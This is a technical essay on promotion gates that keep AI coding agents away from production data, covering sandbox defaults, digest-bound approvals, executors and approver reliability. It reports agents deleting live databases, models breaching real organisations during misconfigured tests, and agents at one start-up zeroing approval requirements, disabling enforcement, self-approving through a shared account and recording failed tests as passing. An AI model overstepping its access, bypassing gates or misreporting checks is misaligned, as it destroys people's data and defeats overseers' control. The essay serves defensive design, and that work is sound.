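Gemini CLI is harder to classify. Mandl and colleagues, who compared vendors' documentation as of October 2026, describe its sandbox as optional, which fits badly with the "closed" label. They add that every tool call needs confirmation in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted. Inventive HQ, a third-party blog, reports that the sandbox is off by default but turns on automatically in "YOLO" mode, which approves every action. Gemini CLI therefore seems fairly closed in what it lets the agent do without asking, but open in what approved commands can reach. Turning on the sandbox when the prompts disappear is sensible, but users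 who approve each command by hand don't get a sandbox unless they turn it on themselves.

None of these defaults distinguishes production from staging. Codex blocks access to a live database because it blocks the whole network, so a developer who opens the network for another reason may open a path to the database too. The team has to make that distinction itself, through credentials and network rules.

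### Do open defaults explain the incidents?

Wang and colleagues argue for closed defaults on the grounds that the open default "is the source of every public incident in our corpus". They name only the Replit deletion and do not list the other incidents, so readers cannot check whether the claim holds for all of them.

Their explanation of the Replit case also varies. They blame the open default, but also an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave a development task write access to production, and they use the case to illustrate permissions that widen over time. The configuration explanation fits the other evidence best, because development and production shared a database at the time. Gradual widening fits poorly, since the agent could reach live data from the start.

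Some of their examples of open defaults are modes a user has to choose, including the YOLO mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's Auto-Run mode. Elsewhere they class Copilot CLI's default as closed and Cursor's as partial.

The DataTalks.Club deletion shows that the claim does not hold in general. Claude Code's default was partial by this classification when Grigorev used it, and he approved the final command himself. The agent at PocketOS was Cursor, whose default was also partial. Closing that default might have stopped the call to Railway, but the account-wide token would still have worked from any other program on that machine.

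In all three deletions, the agent could reach live data without being granted any new access. The agent product's default was one possible source of that access, but the database layout, the token and the shared Terraform set-up mattered at least as much. A team that switches to a product with a more restrictive default but leaves the other three unchanged fixes only part of the problem.

### Replit's two databases

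Replit says that it now gives each app a development database, where the user and the agent experiment, and a production database for the published app, and that the agent can't modify the production database. This separation addresses the flaw that the company's chief executive admitted after the 2025 deletion.

Structural changes still reach production when the user publishes the app. Suppose the agent drops the `fax_number` column from the development database. The live table keeps the column for now. When the user publishes the next version of the app, Replit prepares the same change for production, and the publishing screen flags changes that could remove data. The user can then try the app in a preview, a temporary copy of the production environment with the change applied. Replit alters the live table only after the user approves.

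So the agent can cause the loss of live data without writing to the live database. If the user clicks through the warning, the column and its contents disappear. With two databases, the agent proposes a deletion instead of making it immediately, and the person who publishes is relied on to catch a bad proposal.

That person must notice changes such as a renamed column. If the agent changes `fax_number` to `fax`, the user has to confirm during publishing that this is a rename, or Replit drops the old column's data. The agent's work may look correct in development, where the table contains only a few invented numbers.

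The agent can read production through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit updates with a short delay. It could count how many customers have a fax number before proposing to delete the column. The replica removes one common reason for giving an agent a production password, but it also lets the agent see live customer data. The user, unlike the agent, can edit live records by hand after turning on editing in the database tool.

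The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages. If the app's stored secrets include a connection to another provider, such as Supabase, the app may use that database instead, and development and production could then share one database again. To check for this, Replit suggests looking for a recent live record in the production database, comparing the database addresses and checking the secrets for other connections.

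### When the separation fails

Copying an app can also copy its connection to live data. In Replit's older system, a user who forked, or copied, an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Someone who forked an app to avoid disturbing the original could have changed the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's agent deleted his database.

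Tests of dangerous capabilities rely on the same separation, and a mistake there can harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike the agents in the founders' cases, these models were supposed to attack a target. An instruction not to do damage can't be the main safeguard when the task is to break in, so the boundary around the test has to protect outsiders. Telling the model that its targets are simulated may make a configuration error worse, because the model then has less reason to stop when it reaches a real target.

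A team can check for this error by running a small script in the agent's environment before each run. The script tries to connect to the live database and to an outside address that should be unreachable, and the run starts only if both attempts fail. This check would also catch a sandbox that failed to start, as long as the script runs through the same sandbox as the agent's commands.

Even a working sandbox can let some actions through. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with 94 payloads that a control system should have denied. The sandbox was relevant to 66 of them, and 5 of those (7.6%) still took effect. The experimenters used a relocated copy of their system because the sandbox didn't reliably prevent deletions outside the workspace, and a live run would have destroyed the gate they were measuring.

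The test consisted of actions that should fail, so that percentage doesn't estimate how often ordinary work escapes a sandbox. Five cases are also too few to give a precise rate, but they are a good reason to keep production keys out of the sandbox as well. The test also left out interactive sessions, in which an agent can ask for wider access and a person may agree. When nobody is present, the sandbox denies wider access.

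### Copies that behave differently

An unrealistic copy of production still protects it, because an agent that damages the copy of the customer database leaves the real one intact. The lack of realism becomes a problem when people use a successful run on the copy as evidence that a change is safe to promote.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, says "empirical studies" found behavioural mismatches of 15–30% between simulated and real database operations, but it cites no study for the figure. The only work cited in that passage, ToolEmu, is an example of the simulation method, in which a language model invents the results of tool calls. Without knowing which operations and models the studies compared, a team can't use the range to estimate its own risk.

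Even if the range is right, it applies to invented results and not to staging databases, which run real database software. The same program can still behave differently when it holds different data, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that containers running real code guarantee faithful behaviour is true of the program at most.

Several of the database changes that Replit says need care can work in development and fail in production. An agent can add a required field with no default value to an empty development table, but the same change can fail on a live table that already has rows. Converting a text column to numbers fails if a customer typed "none" in it, and a rule that every email address must be unique fails if two old accounts share one. A preview made from a copy of production should reveal all three problems before publishing, but not effects on anything outside the database, such as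 the finance department's spreadsheet.

Other differences produce no error message. Replit's publishing process doesn't copy triggers, which are rules that the database runs automatically when data changes. If an agent writes a trigger in development that saves each deleted customer record to an archive table, the user can recover every record deleted there. Unless somebody adds the trigger to production separately, a customer record deleted by mistake in production won't be in the archive.

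Promoting a new version of a customer-service agent raises a different problem, because its test environment has to imitate people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real users with language models playing users. The simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite. Only 1.0% of turns by OpenAI's GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3% of human turns. The simulated customers also tended to supply more specific information, such as identification numbers, and the paper concludes that they create an "easy mode" for the agents under test.

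This evidence is about conversations and can't replace the missing database studies, but it limits what a team can infer from a thousand successful test conversations. An agent may cancel the right booking every time a simulated customer provides the booking number, then cancel the wrong one when a real customer with two bookings writes only "cancel it".

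## How does a promotion gate open access to production?

Suppose the agent has dropped `fax_number` from the staging table and the engineer now wants the same change in production. The promotion gate freezes the agent's request, gets approval for exactly that request, and passes it to a separate program, the executor, which has production access. The agent itself doesn't get access. The executor won't run the request if production or the request has changed in a way that matters since the approval.

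### From proposal to execution

For the fax number column, a complete promotion goes like this:

1. The agent submits a script, `drop_fax_number.sql`, and names the production customer database as its target.
2. The gate stores a copy that the agent can't edit and computes its digest, a short fingerprint of the contents. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different digest.
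3. Automated tests run on the stored copy. A dry run on a fresh copy of production reports what the script would do, which in this case is to remove one column containing 3,104 fax numbers.
4. Someone other than the agent reads the script and the dry-run report, then approves that digest for that database until a set time.
5. The gate issues a short-lived database credential to the executor. The agent never receives it.
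6. The executor checks the conditions again immediately before running the script.
7. The executor logs the result. If the change was a mistake, a second script restores the column from a saved copy.

*The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026) cites Google's Binary Authorization for Borg as a precedent for separating author from deployer, because the engineer who deploys a program is not the one who wrote it. The system lets a program run on Google's production clusters only if it has a signed record of the reviewed source code and the build.

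Some designs don't let agents promote anything. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes coding agents that need one approval for an exact version of a plan and another for an exact version of the code in the test environment. People control production releases, and the agents have no authority over database migrations, so an engineer would have to handle the column change.

Designs also differ on who gets the credential. In *xChk* (2026), an approver confirms the action with a passkey, and the service issues a signed grant that lasts about 15 minutes and covers only that action. The agent's own runtime uses the grant to retry the action. This works if the system that performs the action checks the grant, but a runtime that already has the database password can connect without the grant.

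Giving the credential to the executor avoids this problem but makes the executor powerful. In the PostgreSQL database, only a table's owner (or an administrator) can alter the table, and the owner can also delete it. A credential that can drop one column can therefore drop the whole customer table. The executor should be a simple program that runs the stored script and accepts no other instructions, so it can't be a second agent.

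### What an approval has to cover

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. Many familiar prompts don't meet both conditions. If the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can approve. A message to the approver's phone is harder to forge, but if the agent writes the description, the approver may agree to "remove an unused column" while the script does something else. An approval that names only a session or a tool can be reused for a different command.

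A digest prevents this kind of substitution as long as it covers everything that determines the effect. The Replit agent ran `npm run db:push`, and a digest of that command alone would stay the same even if someone rewrote the script behind `db:push` or the table definitions it reads. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) surveys research on this problem, including work that uses the term "approval laundering" for a record that includes the first command but omits the effects it triggers. One proposal in the survey ties the approval to all the files a program depends on and recomputes that set when the program runs.

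Even a complete digest would not have saved Grigorev's course platform. The agent had replaced the state file before he approved `terraform destroy`, so the digest would have matched.

### The admission rule

The executor may run a request x at time t under an approval a only if

h(x) = a.digest ∧ target(x) = a.target ∧ a.approver ≠ a.proposer ∧ t < a.expiry ∧ state(t) = a.state ∧ policy(t) = a.policy

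Here h computes the digest, state(t) is a fingerprint of the relevant part of production, policy(t) is the version of the company's rules in force, and ∧ means "and". If any condition is false, the gate blocks the request.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Same request digest | The agent adds a line that drops `phone_number` after the approval |
| Same target | Someone approves the script for a small regional database, and it runs on the main one |
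| Approver differs from proposer | The agent approves its own script |
| Approval unexpired | The script runs six months late, after the sales team has started collecting fax numbers again |
| Production state unchanged | A colleague adds a feature that needs the column, and the script breaks it |
| Policy unchanged | The company's lawyers forbid the deletion of customer records, and the script deletes some anyway |

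Several designs also allow each approval to be used only once. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists single use among its checks. This restriction hardly matters for the column, because a second attempt would fail with an error. But if a team approves a script that deletes accounts inactive for two years, running it again a month later would delete accounts that nobody reviewed.

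Requests often change after approval. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that had been merged into a shared branch at Bashi AI, the London fintech start-up where he is technical lead. Agents were involved in at least 657 of them. After the team began requiring approval from someone other than the author, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed since they were given. This affected 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter.

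Many of those changes were probably harmless. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main code. In 51, someone had rewritten the branch's history, and in 26, there were new commits on top of the approved version. A digest changes with any edit, harmless or dangerous, so a team that uses digests has to approve some harmless changes again.

### A promotion configuration for the column

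No standard defines the fields of a promotion configuration. An invented one for the fax number column could look like this:

```
kind:             change
request:          drop_fax_number.sql
request_digest:   sha256:7c1e...
target:           production / customer database / customers
proposer:         migration-agent
checks:           staging tests and dry run passed on 7c1e...
expected_effect:  remove column fax_number; no other change
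state_digest:     sha256:41aa...
policy_version:   data-changes 12
approver:         database team, M. Osei
approved_at:      2026-11-10 13:10 UTC
valid_until:      2026-11-10 16:00 UTC
max_uses:         1
executor:         deploy-pipeline
credential_life:  5 minutes
precondition:     saved copy of customer_id and fax_number exists
rollback:         restore_fax_number.sql, sha256:e5b2...
```

The approver signs the whole record, and the gate stores it where the agent can't write. If the agent could change `valid_until` or `target`, it could reuse a genuine approval for something the approver never saw.

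`kind` records that the approval covers a change, not an agent version or an access right.

The precondition has its own field because the executor must be able to check it. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition" written in the review text. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji reports that both changes were merged without the precondition being met.

Deciding what `state_digest` should cover takes more judgement. If it covers every row in the customer table, it becomes invalid whenever a customer changes address, and on a busy site the script may never run. If it covers only the column names, it misses most of what matters. In this example it covers the table's columns, constraints and triggers, including the code the triggers run, but it can't detect the finance department's spreadsheet.

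Now suppose that at 14:20 a colleague adds a trigger that faxes an order confirmation to any customer with a fax number. At 15:00 the executor starts. The script's digest matches, the target is right and the approval has an hour left. The executor obtains its credential, locks the table so that nobody else can alter it, and computes the state fingerprint again:

```
REFUSED  drop_fax_number.sql
reason   production state has changed since review
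expected sha256:41aa...
found    sha256:c09d...
changed  trigger send_fax_confirmation, added 14:20
```

PostgreSQL might well have allowed the deletion, because it doesn't track which columns a trigger's code reads when that code is written in its usual procedural language. The next customer update to fire the trigger would then have failed. After the refusal, the agent can resubmit the script, but the script needs a new approval, and this time the reviewer can see that something uses fax numbers.

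The executor has to lock the table before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, the colleague could add the trigger after the fingerprint is computed but before the table is locked. The lock makes other users of the table wait, so the executor should finish slow work, such as saving the fax numbers, beforehand, and then quickly check under the lock that the saved copy is complete.

### Checking the result before it becomes permanent

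An approval can go out of date without any change to the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that approves marking an invoice as paid, then blocks the vendor and no longer wants the update made. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state, the plan version, the policy, an expiry time and a single use, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval.

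A valid request can also cause changes that don't appear in its text. For example, a database trigger might respond to the invoice update by adding a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch therefore runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that a database can undo until it commits them. Before committing, EffectMatch compares every change with the approved outcome. It commits the changes if they match and otherwise undoes them all.

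The researchers tested this on three PostgreSQL tasks by adding faults that created an extra write, lost a row or altered a value. Direct execution and a rule that checked the SQL text both let all 27 faulty results be committed. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and completed all nine runs without faults. On 12 business tasks, it rejected all 117 runs that produced the wrong result and accepted 27 runs in which a repeated call had done no harm.

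These are good results for the mechanism, but the experimenters chose the faults and specified the exact correct outcome of each task in advance. A real team would need to specify the outcome of every promotion in the same way, or at least of the risky ones. The PostgreSQL version handles row changes and a fixed set of prepared operations, so dropping a column would probably need additional work.

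A payment sent to another company can't be held open like a database transaction. If the reply gets lost, Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain and blocks any work that depends on it. An automatic retry could pay the vendor twice. The log therefore needs a separate entry for "sent, result unknown", which a person or a later check can resolve.

### Four implementations

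*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs with a registry of assets such as prompts. New assets can enter the registry only with the status `development`. To promote one, a proposer and an approver sign with separate keys, and the operator's list ties each key to a person and a role. The approval covers only that proposal. The software then applies the operator's policy and checks the asset's evaluation scores. One person can promote an asset directly only under an explicit policy exception, which the default settings deny.

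All of this exists in released code, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels the registry's promotion gate "works today". The project has a large suite of software tests, but the report presents no new experiments and so no evidence of how much damage the gate prevents. The gate depends on an outside program, Open Policy Agent, to evaluate policies. If that program is missing, NovaFabric prints a warning and allows most of the actions it would normally check, but it still blocks direct promotion to production.

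Rollback can skip the policy check if the registry's history shows that the version was in production before. This helps in an emergency, but a version that the team withdrew because it caused damage would seem to qualify too. An old version may also no longer suit the current production system.

**Promotion work orders.** *Persona–Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot platform for financial firms on which employees and their agents develop material in a personal space. A promotion work order copies an item into the organisation's shared space and records where it came from. The system can create an order only in a "pending approval" state, so no order can skip approval. One approver is enough by default, but riskier items can require two. An audit log records every change of status.

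This kind of promotion copies a document or other asset to a shared version. It doesn't run a command on live data. Later edits to the original don't change the shared version. To keep out edits made during the review, the system must copy the exact version the approver read.

Xi inspected the code paths and access rules and found that mandatory approval covered the route into the shared space. This is weaker evidence than an attempt to break in. In the pilot's experiments, which mostly concern whether changes to an agent's personality affect its work, the platform's access, data-leak and audit checks took about 0.1% of a task's running time, not counting the wait for approval. If other gates are similar, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the approver.

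**Held calls.** *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda, describes a checkpoint between agents and the systems they use. A rule can hold a call, such as an update to a critical issue, until the on-call lead approves or rejects it. Redpanda's production system ties each decision to the request's digest, the person who decided and the policy version. Approval releases only the stored call, which the approver can't edit.

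The released prototype does much less. Tests confirm that it holds the call and sends nothing to the backend, but it can't resume a call after approval. Its digest also leaves out query parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark. A request to delete `/customers?status=closed` would therefore have the same digest as one to delete `/customers?status=active`. This omission is harmless for now because the prototype never sends held calls, but it would be dangerous if the prototype did.

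Millstone and colleagues write that safe resumption would require a complete and unchangeable copy of the request, an authenticated approver, a trusted deadline, protection against reuse and a guard against sending the call twice. In 3,621 trials of their prototype, the rate of forbidden data exposure and effects fell sharply. Those trials tested the checkpoint's other restrictions, so they provide no evidence about human approval.

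Ping Identity's *Managing Production Environments* advises customers of the company's login and identity software to let agents operate a deployment pipeline without giving them write access to production. The agent proposes a configuration change and can start the pipeline, which produces a comparison or dry run for a human or automated reviewer. If the reviewer accepts the change, the pipeline applies it with its own credentials.

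In Ping Identity's example, an agent investigates an outage, decides that a recent deployment caused it and asks the pipeline to restore the last good configuration. The company calls the rollback "fully deterministic". That is true of how the pipeline applies the configuration, but the agent still chose which configuration to restore and could have chosen badly. Ping Identity's page is guidance and reports no test.

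| System | What exists | What the test covered | What remains untested or only designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovaFabric | Released registry with signed proposals and approvals | Software tests of the code | Effect on real damage; ties between signing keys and login accounts |
| Promotion work order | Pilot platform at one firm | The designer's inspection of code paths and access rules | Attempts to bypass approval; production use |
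| Held call | Redpanda's production system and a smaller released prototype | Holding the call and sending nothing | Safe resumption after approval |
| Ping Identity's pipeline | Published guidance built on existing tools | None reported | The whole arrangement with an agent |

### How gates get bypassed

Most bypasses in the published cases needed no clever attack. The agent already had another way in, or could change the gate.

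A gate on the deployment pipeline does not stop changes made through an administrator's web console, the cloud provider's API or a nightly job that runs every script in a certain folder. NovaFabric did not apply its gate to web requests and prompt promotions until version 0.107. A team can find such routes by listing every account that can alter the customer table, then every program that can use one of those accounts. EffectMatch applies a strict version of this check and will not start if it finds a route that it can neither observe nor block.

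At Bashi AI, GitHub's rules protected only the main and production branches. On 14 October 2026 an agent merged seven pull requests through unprotected branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had approvals for older versions of the code, and their automated checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The merges broke no rule, and the combined change later passed the normal gate before reaching the main branch. But if the team had deployed from one of the unprotected branches, the code would have bypassed the gate.

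A leftover credential can bypass a promotion gate. The token the PocketOS agent found would have worked no matter how strict the company's deployment pipeline was. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk but don't always end access on time. PostgreSQL checks a password's expiry date only at login, so an open connection can continue past it. The gate should therefore close the executor's connection as well as let its password expire.

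A shared account can also defeat the rule that the approver must differ from the proposer. Manji's agents worked through his GitHub account. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those by automated update bots) had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In some of these cases he had made the decision himself and in others he had left it to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which.

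NovaFabric had a related flaw in its protected-label feature. The software created a key for any new name, so one person could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. The current version requires existing keys that the operator has tied to known people.

*Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) says that only authorised developers should be able to remove or bypass an approval gate. Manji's account had administrator rights, so his agents could do both. On 29 September an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement for individual merges under a recorded emergency procedure. During this period, 17 merges into protected branches broke the approval or testing rule. Thirteen of them received an approval afterwards,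 and four never did.

An agent that cannot edit the promotion configuration may still be able to change the list of approvers, the tests or the pipeline's own instructions, so those files need protection too. At Bashi AI, a merge script read GitHub's overall status instead of the required test's result and recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the test had not started for the fourth. GitHub's enforcement was off at the time, so nothing else blocked the merges.

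Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting only approvals from listed people and letting only humans change the protection settings. Urgent repairs also need a way through the gate, or someone will switch it off again. A team can prepare an emergency promotion configuration with a short expiry, a named person on call and a review the next day.

A team can also check afterwards for changes that bypassed the gate. Manji used GitHub's records to recalculate whether each merge had a valid approval and a passing test for the exact version merged, without relying on GitHub's own enforcement. For 786 pull requests, this took roughly a thousand read-only requests, few enough to repeat on a schedule. A team can do the same for the customer database by comparing the database's own log of structural changes with the list of completed promotions. If the log contains a dropped column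 that no promotion covers, that change reached production by another route.

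## Who approves a promotion, and how reliable is the approval?

A promotion gate can check whether an approval is genuine, current and tied to the exact script, but not whether the approver was right. For the fax number column, the approver could be the engineer who set the task, another person, a fixed policy or a second model. Each relies on different information and is likely to repeat some of the agent's mistakes.

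### Four approvers and the agent's mistakes

The engineer who asked for the change knows best what they meant, so they will probably notice if the agent misread the request and is about to drop `phone_number`. But they asked for the change because they believed that nobody used the fax numbers. Grigorev was in a similar position when he approved `terraform destroy` without noticing the replaced state file.

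An independent reviewer has less reason to want the task finished, but their knowledge limits what they can catch. A second database engineer who searches the same repository will find no use of `fax_number`, just as the agent did, while someone in the finance department might object immediately.

A fixed policy is a set of rules that a program applies to each request, such as a rule that no script may delete a column containing data unless a saved copy exists. The program checks only the facts its rules mention, so it also can't take the finance spreadsheet into account. But the agent can't persuade the program to approve a request, and gaps in the rules usually have little to do with whatever misled the agent. The exception is a rule that relies on the agent's own work. If the policy accepts any change that passes its tests, and the agent wrote the tests, one misunderstanding can produce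 both a faulty change and a test that the faulty change passes.

A second model can interpret a request using whatever context its designers give it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a model that receives the user's task, the session history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects. The model is instructed to treat all of this as evidence and not to obey any instructions in it. A model that reads the same history as the agent may still draw the same wrong conclusion, especially if the two were trained similarly.

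These shared mistakes matter because the chance of a harmful change reaching production is

P(harm) = P(agent errs) × P(approver misses it | agent erred)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor can be much larger than the approver's miss rate in a general test. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that the approver misses 10% of the harmful changes planted in a test. If the agent's mistakes resemble the planted ones, one request in 10,000 does damage. If half of them depend on something the approver can't see either, the approver misses 55%, and one request in about 1,800 does damage.

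### What coding tools require by default

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined which checks coding tools impose on an agent's work. They archived 121 documentation and policy items covering GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. They picked 71 by judgement and 50 by a rule that ranked each vendor's pages by the words in their web addresses.

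The paper tabulates 18 mechanisms from this material. It explains how the documents were chosen but apparently not how it arrived at these 18, and one of its charts includes four review tools that the table omits. The counts therefore apply only to this list, not to coding tools in general.

In 15 of the mechanisms, the work can't proceed without a check. A person does the check in 12 of these, and a program or agent does it in the other three.

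| Default | Mechanism | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| On | Approval before automated workflows run on Copilot's pull requests | Person |
| On | Copilot's agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | Person |
| On | Claude Code's permission prompt before commands that change the system | Person |
| On in auto mode | Claude Code blocks merging a pull request no human has approved, and approving its own | Person, after a model's block |
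| On in auto mode | Claude Code blocks production deployments and migrations | Person, after a model's block |
| On, except for enterprise organisations and in secure mode | Devin's prompt before a hosted deployment | Person |
| Off | Required approvals; approval by someone other than the pusher; cancelling outdated approvals; code-owner review; deployment reviewers | Person |
| Off until the user selects plan mode | Plan approval before edits in Claude Code and Cursor | Person |
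| Off | Required status checks; Cursor's agent approval below a risk threshold; Cursor's merge queue | Program or agent |

The vendors state the six "on" defaults, but Farrag and Saber inferred the nine "off" ones, mostly from instructions for turning the feature on. The table also makes Claude Code look stricter than it is, because in auto mode the classifier's blocks replace most of the permission prompts rather than adding to them.

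GitHub's "approval by non-pusher" is the entry closest to non-author approval. It requires a person to act but is off by default. The pusher is whoever uploads a change to the branch, who isn't always the person who opened the pull request. Without the rule, a colleague could add a line to someone else's migration script and then approve the result. For Copilot's agent, GitHub also ignores approval from the user who assigned the task, but this only matters if the team has turned on required approvals.

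For production deployments and migrations, Farrag and Saber correctly record a person as the acting party because a person has to retry a blocked action by hand, but a classifier model determines whether the action is blocked. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. If the engineer who set the task types "run this migration on production", the classifier may well let the script through, which leaves the decision with that engineer.

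The block is off in unattended runs and was off for Enterprise and API customers when Farrag and Saber collected the pages in August 2026. Farrag missed it on his first reading and Saber found it later, so an ordinary team could easily be unsure what protection it has.

Cursor's agent approval is unusual because the agent assesses each change and can then approve it. GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's code review on 1 September 2026, off by default. Farrag and Saber point out that these approvals don't show whether anybody read the change. A promotion gate that accepts any approval on GitHub could therefore let through a change that only models had examined.

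### How Anthropic tested a model as approver

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and edit files inside the project without review by a classifier, which checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the classifier's decision. When Anthropic restored both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. This design should reduce the mistakes that the agent and classifier share, but it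 can also leave the classifier without information it needs. For example, if a settings file determines whether `migrate drop_fax_number` runs on staging or production, the classifier may not be able to tell which.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
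| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to promotions and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones an agent and its reviewers are most likely to share.

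In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The person who set the task would have known that the request didn't cover this.

Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the same developer made both the proposer and the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with another company's model, which would have helped show how many mistakes come from shared training.

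For its August 2026 announcement of the new default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. From the published totals it is possible to work out how often they missed the same command:

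| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The comparison involves two reviewers, not a reviewer and the agent that made the proposal, but it suggests that miss rates shouldn't be multiplied as if approvers were independent.

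Human approval performed poorly in these results, though it would probably do better at a real production gate. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a throwaway environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, but it still advises users to review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves. That advice is reasonable if people read a single migration script more carefully than the last in a long series of prompts, but the study didn't test this.

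### More changes than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

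| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It is hard to believe that reviewers read each change as carefully as before, although a careful reviewer may have nothing to say.

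The decline doesn't seem to come from people approving AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they spent about 20% longer in review. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests had a lower rate of human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it reflects differences between contributors more than between kinds of code. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

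The company's merge and revert rates changed little despite the thinner review. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. The researchers reasonably take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would probably have reverted more changes if lenient review had let in many that broke things immediately.

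The merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because reviewers who approved everything would produce a very high one. The revert rate is better evidence, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed and chose to revert. It can also fall while reverts increase, if pull requests increase faster. At this company, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

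Both rates can miss a fault like the one with the fax number column. A reviewer approves the script and it merges normally. Seven weeks later, the finance department's quarterly report fails. An engineer restores the fax numbers from a saved copy instead of reverting the script, so the revert count doesn't change. He et al. also looked for bug fixes within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change and found no clear increase, but this fault would have appeared too late to be included.

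Farrag and Saber cite older work by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, in which components with little participation in review had more defects after release. This correlation doesn't show that the lack of review caused the defects, since neglected components may get both less review and worse code.

A team can check how well its approvers work by planting a test, as Anthropic did. It could occasionally submit a plainly wrong promotion, with the executor set to refuse it whatever the approver decides, and count how many approvers object.

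### Do repeated prompts train people to accept?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to its later announcement. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless.

The tester study is stronger evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

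Many users also stop the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effects contributed to 31. For instance, a user can't tell from a prompt for `python3 setup.py` what the script will do.

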